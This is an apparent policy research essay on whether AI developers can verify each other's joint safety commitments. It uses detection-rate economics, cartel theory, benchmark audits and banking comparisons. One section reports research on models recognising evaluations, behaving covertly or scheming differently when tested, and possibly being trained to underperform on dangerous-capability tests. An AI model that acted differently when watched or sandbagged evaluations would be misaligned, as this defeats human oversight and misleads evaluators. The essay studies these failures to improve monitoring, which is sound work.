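A better detection rate matters to a developer only if it changes what the developer can expect to gain. Suppose a breach is worth a certain gain, and every accusation brings a penalty, such as lost customers or a worse relationship with regulators. A developer that breaches the commitment gets the gain but risks the penalty at the detection rate. One that complies still risks the penalty at the false-alarm rate, since the monitor sometimes accuses the innocent. Compliance therefore pays if

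**(detection rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty ≥ gain from breach**

The economics of law enforcement uses the same subtraction. As Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain, the standard theory treats convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally harmful to deterrence. Baker and Malani describe the difference between the penalties for guilt and innocence as a wedge, and a larger wedge gives people a stronger reason to comply.

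With a penalty of 3 and a gain of 1, the left side of the condition in the comparison between developers is about 0.5 with separate protocols, 2.3 with a common protocol for similar systems, and 0.4 with a common protocol for dissimilar systems. Only the common protocol for similar systems meets the condition. For compliance to be the better choice, the penalty would have to rise to about 6 with separate protocols and to more than 8 with a common protocol for dissimilar systems.

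The monitor could also make its alarm more sensitive. With separate protocols, the difference between the two rates is largest when the alarm goes off at a gap of 5 points, halfway between no breach and a 10-point breach. Even then, the left side is 0.996, just short of the gain, and the monitor would accuse a third of innocent developers.

A developer can also choose how large a breach to commit. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a branch of game theory that assumes a violator plans strategically against an inspector. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the breach, a 1-point breach is worth 0.1. With the well-fitting common protocol, the monitor catches such a breach about 8% of the time, so cheating raises the expected penalty by only 0.09, which is less than the gain. A good protocol therefore limits how large a breach can be and still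 benefit the developer, but very small breaches remain worthwhile.

### Estimating the fit error

All of this depends on d, which a monitor can't observe directly but can estimate by running each model in both a common and an adapted harness. The model's true capability contributes equally to both scores, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The average gap across many developers estimates the shared error. The spread of the gaps is √(b² + d² + 2e²), where b is now the spread of the errors in the adapted tests.

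The monitor needs a second adapted test of each model, built by a different team, to separate b from d. The gap between the two adapted scores has a spread of √(2b² + 2e²). With dissimilar systems, the monitor would find spreads of about 13.1 and 11.7. If it knew the noise from repeated runs, it could then work out that b is 8 and d is 10. This requires many models, because with only six developers the estimate of each spread would typically be off by about 30%.

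The monitor can then remove part of the fit error by averaging the two scores, with more weight on the more accurate test. For dissimilar systems, the best weights are about 40% for the common test and 60% for the adapted one. This reduces the spread of the difference between two developers from 14.4 points to 9.1, and the monitor catches 29% of 10-point gaps, more than with either test alone. However, the left side of the incentive condition is still only about 0.7. The correction also depends on developers making an honest effort on their adapted tests, because averaging helps a developer that doesn't to avoid detection.

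### Punishment by rivals

Courts don't penalize companies for breaking a voluntary safety commitment, so much of the penalty may have to come from the other signatories, who can stop keeping the promise themselves. Economists have studied this problem in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each member profits if everyone keeps to the agreement, and profits even more if it cheats while the others comply. A joint safety commitment can create the same incentives, although its purpose is to protect the public.

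*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) is the classic account of how firms can cooperate when they can't directly observe each other's behavior. In its model, each firm keeps its output secret, but all firms see the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has sold too much or only that demand has fallen. The cartel can survive if its members start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level and return to cooperation after a fixed time. No firm then has a reason to cheat, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members still have to fight these price wars, because firms would gain by cheating if low prices went unpunished.

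By the same logic, a safety commitment that depends on mutual punishment will sometimes break down even when everyone has kept it. If the signatories compare models four times a year with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19%. Similar systems and a common protocol make the test more accurate, so the monitor could raise its alarm threshold from 6.6 points to 11.7, and signatories in the example above would still do better by complying. The false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.2%, and the chance of a needless breakdown in a year would fall to less than 1%.

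Green and Porter assume that all firms see the same price, that the market continues indefinitely under similar conditions, and that firms care enough about future profits. Frontier developers see some of the same evidence, such as model reports and public incidents. But a developer that expects to win a decisive lead within a few years has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do afterwards. The punishment is also much less suitable for AI, because a price war benefits customers, whereas developers that respond to a breach by dropping their own safeguards endanger people who had no part in it. A targeted penalty would be better, but it requires knowing which developer committed the breach.

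*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) states that requirement precisely. It proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The central condition is that, for any two players, the public evidence must differ depending on which of them deviated. An industry average fails this condition because it rises by the same amount whichever developer has crossed a threshold. Results published under code letters, as in the institutes' joint exercise, also fail it. Scores that name each developer can meet it, even if they contain a lot of error. Accuracy matters more when players are impatient, as frontier developers probably are.

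### Is a common protocol a better signal?

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that a better signal enlarges the set of outcomes that players with a given degree of patience can sustain. One signal is better than another, in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, if adding random noise to the first could produce the second. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain that when signals are public, a better one cannot hurt the players, because they can always agree to act on a noisier version of it.

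A common protocol often fails to meet Blackwell's definition. In the error model above, with n developers, it meets it only if

**d² + n × c² ≤ b²**

For one developer, this is the condition for a better threshold check. For two developers, with b = 8 and c = 5, d can be at most about 3.7, so similar systems still qualify. For six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, no value of d is small enough, because 6c² is 150, which is more than b², 64.

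The condition gets stricter with more developers because averaging several scores partly cancels the errors of separate protocols but leaves a shared error in full. The average score of six similar systems has a spread of 3.4 points with separate protocols and 5.1 with a common one. The common protocol would make it much easier to see which developer was ahead, but harder to notice that all six had become more dangerous together. In that case, Kandori's theorem does not guarantee that a common protocol makes cooperation easier.

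The theorem also assumes that signals are public and that the same game repeats unchanged. Neither condition really holds for developers, because they rely partly on private information and their research changes the capabilities and incentives they will have in the next round. A larger set of sustainable outcomes can also include bad ones, and the theorem doesn't show that developers would choose a good one.

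### Why some cartels keep secrets from their own members

Some cartels limit what their members learn about each other's sales, which suggests that better information can hinder cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how members of a cartel in isostatic graphite passed around a calculator on which each firm secretly entered its sales, so that everyone could see only the total. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregate statistics.

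According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, more information helps members detect cheating and adjust the agreement to current conditions, but it also helps a cheat choose the best moment and method. In their simplest example, two sellers each fill a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before they know the weather. One can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half the monopoly profit. If a forecaster tells them the weather first, both bring whatever will sell and have to share a reduced profit.

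Their main theorem describes a cartel in which each firm has a home market and promises to stay out of the others. Under certain conditions, better information about rivals makes this agreement harder to sustain, meaning that firms have to be more patient to keep it. The most important condition is that a firm always knows when a rival has entered its home market. Each firm also needs no information about foreign markets to set its own prices, and all firms know each other's costs. A more technical condition keeps the signals about different prices separate. Extra information therefore doesn't help firms catch cheats or run the cartel, and only shows a potential cheat where demand is high.

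In one of their examples, demand in each market is either 3 or 4, and supplying a foreign market costs 1. If demand stays the same from one period to the next 90% of the time, then by their formulas a cheat who sees only total industry sales can make a profit of about 1.07 in a typical foreign market, while a cheat who sees every firm's prices and sales can make 1.35. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a real bidding cartel that worked on a similar principle. When the cartel feared defection, it hid the winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose, so that they couldn't be sure of undercutting it.

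The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety commitments, because its main condition fails. Developers can't always tell when a rival has broken a promise, which is why they would want a common measure. The more relevant results are Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples in which firms can't perfectly detect entry, or need outside information to set their own prices. In those cases an intermediate amount of transparency can be best.

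This suggests that safety commitments should treat evidence of compliance differently from information about a developer's plans. Test results, descriptions of safeguards and auditors' findings help a monitor detect a breach. The expected dates and size of the next training run, which Belfield's proposed format includes, can also help, but a rival could use them to work out when cutting corners would gain it the most. Some information about plans also helps developers coordinate, for example on a conditional slowdown. Developers could give the more sensitive details to an evaluator that tells the other developers only whether each company has met the conditions.

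In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse an intermediary of this kind that knows market demand or costs and chooses what to tell competing firms to maximise their joint profit. Its best policy is to reveal low values exactly and pool high ones together. The model is about prices, and nobody has shown that the same policy would be best for safety. But it shows that what an intermediary conceals can matter as much as how accurate its information is.

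### Developers with different products

Differences between systems can make cooperation harder even before anyone measures them. Thomadsen and Rhee (2007), in *Costly Collusion in Differentiated Industries*, found that when collusion is costly to set up or maintain, firms with less similar products have more difficulty sustaining it. Earlier theory ignored these costs and found that, under some common models, product differences could help firms sustain collusion.

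One reason is that firms with very different products don't compete much anyway, so an agreement not to compete brings them little. For example, two close rivals that would each gain 10 from an agreement can afford monitoring that costs each of them 2, but two distant rivals that would each gain only 1.5 cannot. Colombo (2013), in *Product differentiation and collusion sustainability when collusion is costly*, qualified the result by showing that collusion becomes easier to sustain if the gains from it rise as products become more different, and harder if they fall.

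The assumption about cost clearly holds for safety commitments, since testing, auditors and common software all require money and staff. It is less clear that the assumption about gains holds. Mutual restraint protects developers from losing customers to a less careful rival, and this gain probably shrinks when they serve different markets. But restraint also helps them avoid a catastrophe or a public backlash against the whole industry, which would affect a developer of chatbots and a developer of open models alike. Thomadsen and Rhee's result therefore applies better to promises that mainly restrain competition than to those that prevent a common disaster. Differences between AI systems also tend to increase fit error and the cost of adapting tests, two effects that cartel models of product differences don't include.

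### When developers choose whether to sign

Cartel models usually take membership as given, but a developer can refuse to join a voluntary commitment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that includes this choice. Pairs of developers race for a large prize. A careless developer moves faster than a careful one but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

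In the main example, carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Suppose it also carries a 60% risk of disaster. Two careful developers can each expect half the prize, or 0.5. Two careless ones can each expect 0.4 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.3, after adjusting for their greater speed. But a careless developer racing against a careful one can expect 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the careful one gets nothing. (These figures leave out small amounts of income and safety costs during the race.) So each is tempted to be careless, though both would be better off if neither were. The dilemma exists when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, carelessness is better for the pair as well, and above it, developers learn to be careful without any agreement.

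Han and colleagues then let each developer decide whether to sign a mutual promise to be careful. Some sign and keep the promise, some sign and cheat, and some refuse to sign and are openly careless or careful. A fifth type signs, keeps the promise and punishes cheats by slowing them down, which also slows its own progress somewhat. Over time, developers tend to copy the types that do best.

At low risk, the openly careless type dominates. The type that punishes cheats dominates in the lower part of the dilemma range, and at higher risk, developers are mostly careful without signing. Refusing to sign brings little advantage in the dilemma range because signatories are careful only towards others who sign. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes cheats instead. If nobody can sign and the punishment applies to all careless developers, it can suppress risk-taking that would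 have benefited both developers. When punishment sets the punisher back a lot relative to its effect, some cheats survive.

The claim that carelessness is sometimes best depends on the model's assumption that in a disaster, only the careless developer loses anything, and it loses only its own gains. A serious accident with frontier AI could also harm the public and other developers, so the range in which carelessness is better for everyone would be smaller and might not exist.

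The players also recognise every violation without error, which is what a common protocol is supposed to make easier. Substituting the detection rates above gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the monitor catches only 22% of violations, as with separate protocols, a cheat's average speed is 1.28, while false alarms slow an honest signatory to 0.95, so the cheat still wins the race. At the 80% detection rate for similar systems, the cheat averages 0.70 and loses to the honest signatory.

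False alarms can also discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme, because only signatories face them. An honest developer that expects false alarms to reduce its average speed from 1 to 0.95 has a small reason not to sign, and a stronger one if the protocol suits its system badly. If the monitor wrongly assumed that dissimilar systems were similar, its false-alarm rate would be 32% and an honest signatory's average speed would fall to 0.68. A careful developer with an unusual system might then be better off not signing.

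## Does a known common test invite gaming and shared errors?

The calculations above assume a common test's errors are accidental. But once developers know a test, they can train their models to score well on it, its questions can leak into training data, and models may behave differently when they recognise it. The test can also be faulty from the start. Any of these problems can mislead every monitor at once, because all the monitors rely on the same scores.

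The direction of the error matters as much as its size. A model that has already seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the test marks right answers as wrong, the model looks less dangerous than it is, and the developer may leave out safeguards it needs.

### Cars built to pass a test

The car industry shows how far companies can adapt to a fixed test. For years the European Union measured new cars' fuel use and emissions in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through the same schedule of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers knew the exact schedule, and the rules let them prepare test cars in ways few owners would. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with records of fuel use on the road. Cars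 from 2001 emitted about 9% more on the road than in the official test, and cars from 2015 about 42% more. With gaps of that size, a 30% fall in the official average over the period would have meant a fall of only about 9% on the road.

Much of this was legal, but Volkswagen broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, published road measurements showing that two Volkswagen models emitted nitrogen oxides far above the American limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

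Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the cars passed it. From September 2017 the EU also required new models to pass a road test that measured nitrogen oxides with portable instruments. It first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, then 1.43 times. It also replaced the old laboratory cycle with a more realistic one, but carbon dioxide figures still came from the laboratory. The gap between those figures and emissions on the road shrank, then began to widen again. For cars in Germany, the ICCT put it at about 8% in 2018 and about 14% in 2022.

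The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. A portable instrument can measure a car's emissions on a real road, which are what the law limits, but nobody can wait for real attacks to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, whereas a model can learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it, so investigators might find no culprit and no incriminating document. Car makers also always wanted low emissions readings, while AI developers want high scores on tests that impress customers and low scores on tests where a high score would delay a release.

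A common test gives developers a fixed target to prepare for, and outsiders can seldom tell how much of an AI model's improvement comes from that preparation. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks, 731 of them public, taken from real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), the pass rate of frontier models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but it's impossible to tell how much from the pass rate alone. Preparing for a test of dangerous capability would instead mean training a model to do badly on the kind of question in the test while leaving related abilities intact.

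### Leaked questions

Developers can also train on a test without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of 500 programming problems, comes from public software projects, and developers collect training data from the same places. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned versions of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some problems, each of the three models reproduced the human programmer's fix or details of the problem text word for word.

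OpenAI doesn't say how many problems had leaked, but one of its figures suggests that the effect could be large. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, often because the hidden tests required something that the problem description didn't mention. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by lucky guesses, but a monitor who read that rise as growing ability could have been entirely wrong.

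Leaks can also distort comparisons, since companies train on different data and some models will have seen more of the answers than others. Monitors have little information to help them correct for this. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can notice that it is being tested even if the questions were kept out of its training data. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,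 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These scores overstate how often models notice a test without being asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, provided that the models answer honestly. Models also mistake real use for testing, and in a separate trial with real coding sessions, about half of their verdicts were "test". Using questions chosen for one model to measure recognition in others adds further error, and one such set underestimated the other models' scores by up to 0.08.

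Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also looked for signs of test recognition in models' internal activity. Anthropic found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A monitor who reads only what the model writes would probably miss some of these cases.

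It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed that awareness and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

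Other researchers have found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently in it, although it examined this in depth in just one model. So a monitor can't apply a standard correction to every model that recognises a test.

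Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity that a monitor would need:

**evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in ordinary use**

In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the test rate is 20 percentage points lower than the rate in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, which is above the claimed limit. Running the same test more often doesn't reveal this gap. Averaging results from test-like and ordinary conditions doesn't reveal it either, because a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The evaluator has to measure the two conditions separately, but for some dangerous tasks there is no ordinary use to measure.

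A model's recognition of a test mainly undermines reassuring results. If the model completes a dangerous task, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. Sometimes recognition leaves no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

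Models can probably recognise a widely used test more easily, because people discuss and quote it online. But a developer's private test can also look artificial, and outsiders are less likely to find out if it does.

### Faulty tests

A test can mislead monitors even if no developer prepares for it and no model recognises it. In 2026, OpenAI audited both programming tests, and the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems.

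| Test | Problems in the test | Problems found faulty | Share of the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 of 138 audited | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by software engineers | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found faults in 59.4% of them. The Decoder reported that figure as a share of the whole benchmark, but the true share is unknown because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems.

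Many of the faults made the tests too strict. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. Scores would then level off near that ceiling even if models kept improving.

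SWE-bench Pro also had faults in the opposite direction, with some tests so lax that incomplete work could pass. An 80.3% pass rate means about 587 tasks, but by the lower count of faults only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Other passes may have come from copying rather than programming ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' records.

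The errors in FrontierMath came close to affecting all models equally. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting them raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors would have mattered little to a monitor who only compared developers, but one who relied on a fixed threshold could have been badly wrong. Suppose a commitment requires safeguards once a model solves half the problems, and the answer key is wrong for 30% of them. A model that can solve 60% of the problems, whether or not the key is right, would score only 42%, as would any equally capable rival, so neither would trigger the safeguards.

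Careful review didn't prevent any of this. Three experts had independently checked each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated from second reviews of a sample that about 1 in 20 of the new test's problems needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, in June, was 42%. Some of those errors may have been minor, but a quality estimate published with a new test is not a reliable guide to its faults.

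### Secret, changing and unannounced tests

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against leaks and preparation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists only twelve of its 338 problems as public. But secrecy also means few people can look for mistakes, and errors in FrontierMath went uncorrected for about nineteen months. Writing new questions is also expensive, because experts have to invent problems that appear nowhere else and check each other's answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

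Someone also has to pay for the questions, and the payer may want access to them. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions and owns them. At the launch in 2024, it had access to all 300 problem statements and was due to receive all but 50 of the solutions, which Besiroglu and colleagues planned to withhold for a separate check. There is no evidence here that OpenAI misused this access, but it had an opportunity to prepare that its rivals lacked. Signatories to a joint commitment could pay into a common fund and leave the questions with an evaluator. Even then, testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, so the developer would have to agree not to keep or read them.

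Evaluators can limit the damage from a leak by rotating the questions. If a test has 200 questions and the evaluator replaces a quarter of them every six months, it needs 100 new ones a year, and no question is in use for more than two years. The new questions may be harder or easier than those they replace, so some questions must carry over between rounds to make the results comparable. Developers have had the longest time to learn these older questions, but evaluators can also use them to detect leaks. If a model does much better on them than on equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on them.

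Surprise tests address a different kind of preparation, in which a company tests one version of a model and releases another. An evaluator could check for this by buying ordinary access to a released model and testing it without telling the company, much as the West Virginia researchers tested ordinary cars on the road. This would not measure an unreleased model, or what a model can do with its safeguards off, because both tests require the developer's cooperation. In those cases the evaluator can still withhold the questions or the test date from the developer, but the model may recognise the test anyway.

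Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, for example by removing a model's last answer and having the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues examined how realistic such material is, the models' verdicts still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation, even after the researchers had replaced up to nine messages. Realistic tests also require access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems. Ordinary conversations contain few of the dangerous requests that matter most for a threshold.

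### Several tests for one claim

If one test may be faulty, monitors can ask for several. In the error model above, averaging three tests with independent faults would reduce the spread of the shared error from 5 points to 2.9, at about three times the cost.

Real tests may share their faults, however. After its February audit, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to the new test, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the change as giving a clearer signal. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding similar faults in it. Both tests take their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote the checks for one particular change and never meant them as a fair exam. A monitor with both scores would therefore have had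 much less than two independent pieces of evidence. A better second test would have a different source, answer format and authors.

The signatories also need to agree in advance how to combine the results. If a high score on any one of three tests raises an alarm, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a compliant developer has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm when the errors are independent. If an alarm requires high scores on all three, a falsely low score on one test can hide a breach.

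### Revision breaks the record

Even a good test eventually becomes too easy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them well. Saturation at this level was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Revising tests every two years would therefore be too late for many of them, so a schedule should also allow earlier revision when an audit finds serious faults.

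Each revision interrupts the series of results that a monitor uses to track change over time. In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates of models' time horizons, which cut recent values by up to 20%. Suppose the correction cut an older model's published horizon from 10 hours to 8, and a new model then gets 9.6 hours on the corrected scale. A monitor who compares 9.6 with the original 10 sees a slight decline, although the true change is a 20% improvement. The monitor cannot fix this by multiplying every old figure by 0.8, because other values fell by less. The correction also changes the estimated rate of progress, which matters for any threshold based on that rate.

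TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* describes a similar confusion from 2025. In April, Epoch's tests gave OpenAI's o3 a score of about 10% on FrontierMath, well below the figure OpenAI had announced the previous December. The article points out that OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had changed. No one could tell from the two figures alone whether OpenAI had exaggerated.

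The remedy is to run some older models on the new version too, as Epoch did after its correction, and to keep the old results available under a version number. Rerunning models costs money, and it becomes impossible when a company withdraws an old model. Commitments also need a rule about which version counts. A developer that released a model in May, when it scored below the threshold, has not necessarily broken its promise if the model scores above the threshold on a corrected test in June. But the developer should have to add safeguards from then on, because the danger is the same no matter when anyone discovers it.

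### The risk of letting developers choose

Developers could avoid these shared failures by each using their own tests, and some of the errors would then point in different directions. But private tests can also leak, contain mistakes and look artificial, and a developer that chooses its own can pick the most flattering. In the earlier example, that almost eliminated the chance of catching a breach. The faults in SWE-bench Verified would also have been much harder for outsiders to find if only one company had used it.

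Common tests attract scrutiny because many people depend on them. Audits also require less human work now that AI can do much of the initial checking. For SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, so the engineers didn't have to review all 731. But an auditor can have a conflict of interest. OpenAI competes on the tests it audited, and The Decoder notes that leaked answers can make rivals, particularly open-source models, look better, so a company may gain by discrediting a test. OpenAI's findings seem sound where it published examples that others can inspect, but signatories shouldn't leave audits of a common safety test to one of the companies that take it.

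The evidence favours a common test for joint commitments, provided that a low score alone is never enough to show that a model is below a threshold. The developer should also need a low score on a test from a different source, with questions the developer hasn't seen. A high score on the common test should be enough to require safeguards, unless the developer can show that leaked answers or a fault in the test caused it.

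## What happened when banks, accountants and nuclear inspectors used common measures?

A large bank may use its own model to estimate how risky its assets are, but supervisors don't let the estimate count below a minimum that every bank calculates by the same method. They adopted this rule after experiments in which banks assessed identical assets and got very different answers. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have also used common measures for decades. In accounting, a common format achieved little where nobody enforced it. Nuclear inspectors found that uniform rules suited some countries much better than others.

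### Banks that assessed identical assets

A bank pays for its lending partly with deposits and other debt and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses. Regulators set a minimum for the capital ratio:

**capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, so a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million. Central banks and supervisors agree on the international rules through the Basel Committee. The committee's first rules, Basel I, fixed the weights for broad classes of asset. Basel II let banks with approved models estimate the risk themselves. The committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared the two systems at 67 banks. The banks' average weights ranged from 22% to 64% under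 Basel I and from 11% to 62% under Basel II.

The rules were partly meant to increase variation, since a bank that lends to safe borrowers needs less capital. Differences in what the banks owned explained up to three quarters of the variation, and the rest came from the methods that banks and supervisors used. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found that banks disclosed too little about their trading for investors to tell how much of a difference between banks reflected actual risk.

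To isolate the effect of method, the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same invented portfolios. The larger of its two trading exercises, described in its *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book* (2013), covered 17 banks in nine countries. Over two weeks in June 2013, the banks ran their models on 35 portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit products. Ten of the banks also assessed seven portfolios of more complex credit products. Supervisors then visited six banks to find out why their results differed.

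For the largest of the 35 portfolios, which combined the simple and complex products in all the others, capital requirements ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Part of the disagreement was about how far gains on some positions would offset losses on others. One bank cut its estimate for this portfolio by 60% to account for these offsets, and another by 87%. Even if the two had agreed about every individual position, their estimates would have been 40% and 13% of the same total, a threefold difference.

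The Committee also recalculated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time over a given period. When it used the same length of historical data and the same statistical steps for every bank, the variation among banks fell by only about a third. The remaining variation came from differences in the profits and losses that each bank's model calculated for the portfolio under past market conditions. Agreeing on a few visible settings might have a similarly limited effect on AI tests, because the harness and the grader would still differ.

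Making one part of the calculation the same for every bank could increase the variation. Supervisors multiply the model's result by at least 3, and by more for some banks. In the first exercise, using the same multiplier for every bank cut the spread of requirements from 31% of the average to 23%. In the second, it raised the spread for the largest portfolio from 26% to 30%. This may be because supervisors had set higher multipliers for some banks whose models gave low results, and using a common multiplier removed that correction.

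### Agreement on order, disagreement on level

The Basel Committee ran a separate exercise for lending. Thirty-two banks from 13 jurisdictions estimated risk for a common list of governments, banks and companies, and the Committee compared the estimates wherever enough banks had lent to the same borrower. The banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. Similarly, an AI developer using private tests might correctly find that each of its models is more capable than the last, but still place them all on the wrong side of a threshold.

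To show how much the disagreement affected capital ratios, the Committee assumed that each bank had a ratio of 10%, then replaced the bank's own risk weights for these kinds of loan with the group's median. The ratio changed by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks. The lowest ratio was 7.8%, which means that bank's risk-weighted assets would have been about 28% higher with the median weights. The highest was 11.8%.

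Only two of the ten outliers had risk estimates low enough to raise their capital ratios by more than a percentage point. The other eight had been more cautious than their peers, so most of these gaps probably didn't come from banks gaming their models. Most banks could still have underestimated risk, since the median they were compared with would then be too low as well. For loans to banks and companies, models at all but two of the participants gave lower average risk weights than the standard method. The Committee couldn't tell whether the models were more accurate or too lenient, because nobody knows the true level of risk.

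Governments and large banks rarely default, so lenders have little data on what share of a loan they would lose if one did. Many banks applied one figure to most of their loans of a given kind. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Large-scale misuse of AI is rarer still, so developers' estimates of its likelihood may vary at least as much.

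### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee compromised between letting banks use their own risk models and requiring a standard method. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) states that banks' models should in principle measure risk more accurately, but that banks have an incentive to produce low estimates. The reforms ended the use of models for some risks, including shares and operational failures, and set minimum values for some inputs to the models that were still allowed. They also created the output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

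In an invented example, three banks each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and must hold capital of 10%.

| Own model's result | Result after the floor | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €40 billion | €72.5 billion | €7.25 billion |
| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €7.25 billion |
| €80 billion | €80 billion | €8 billion |

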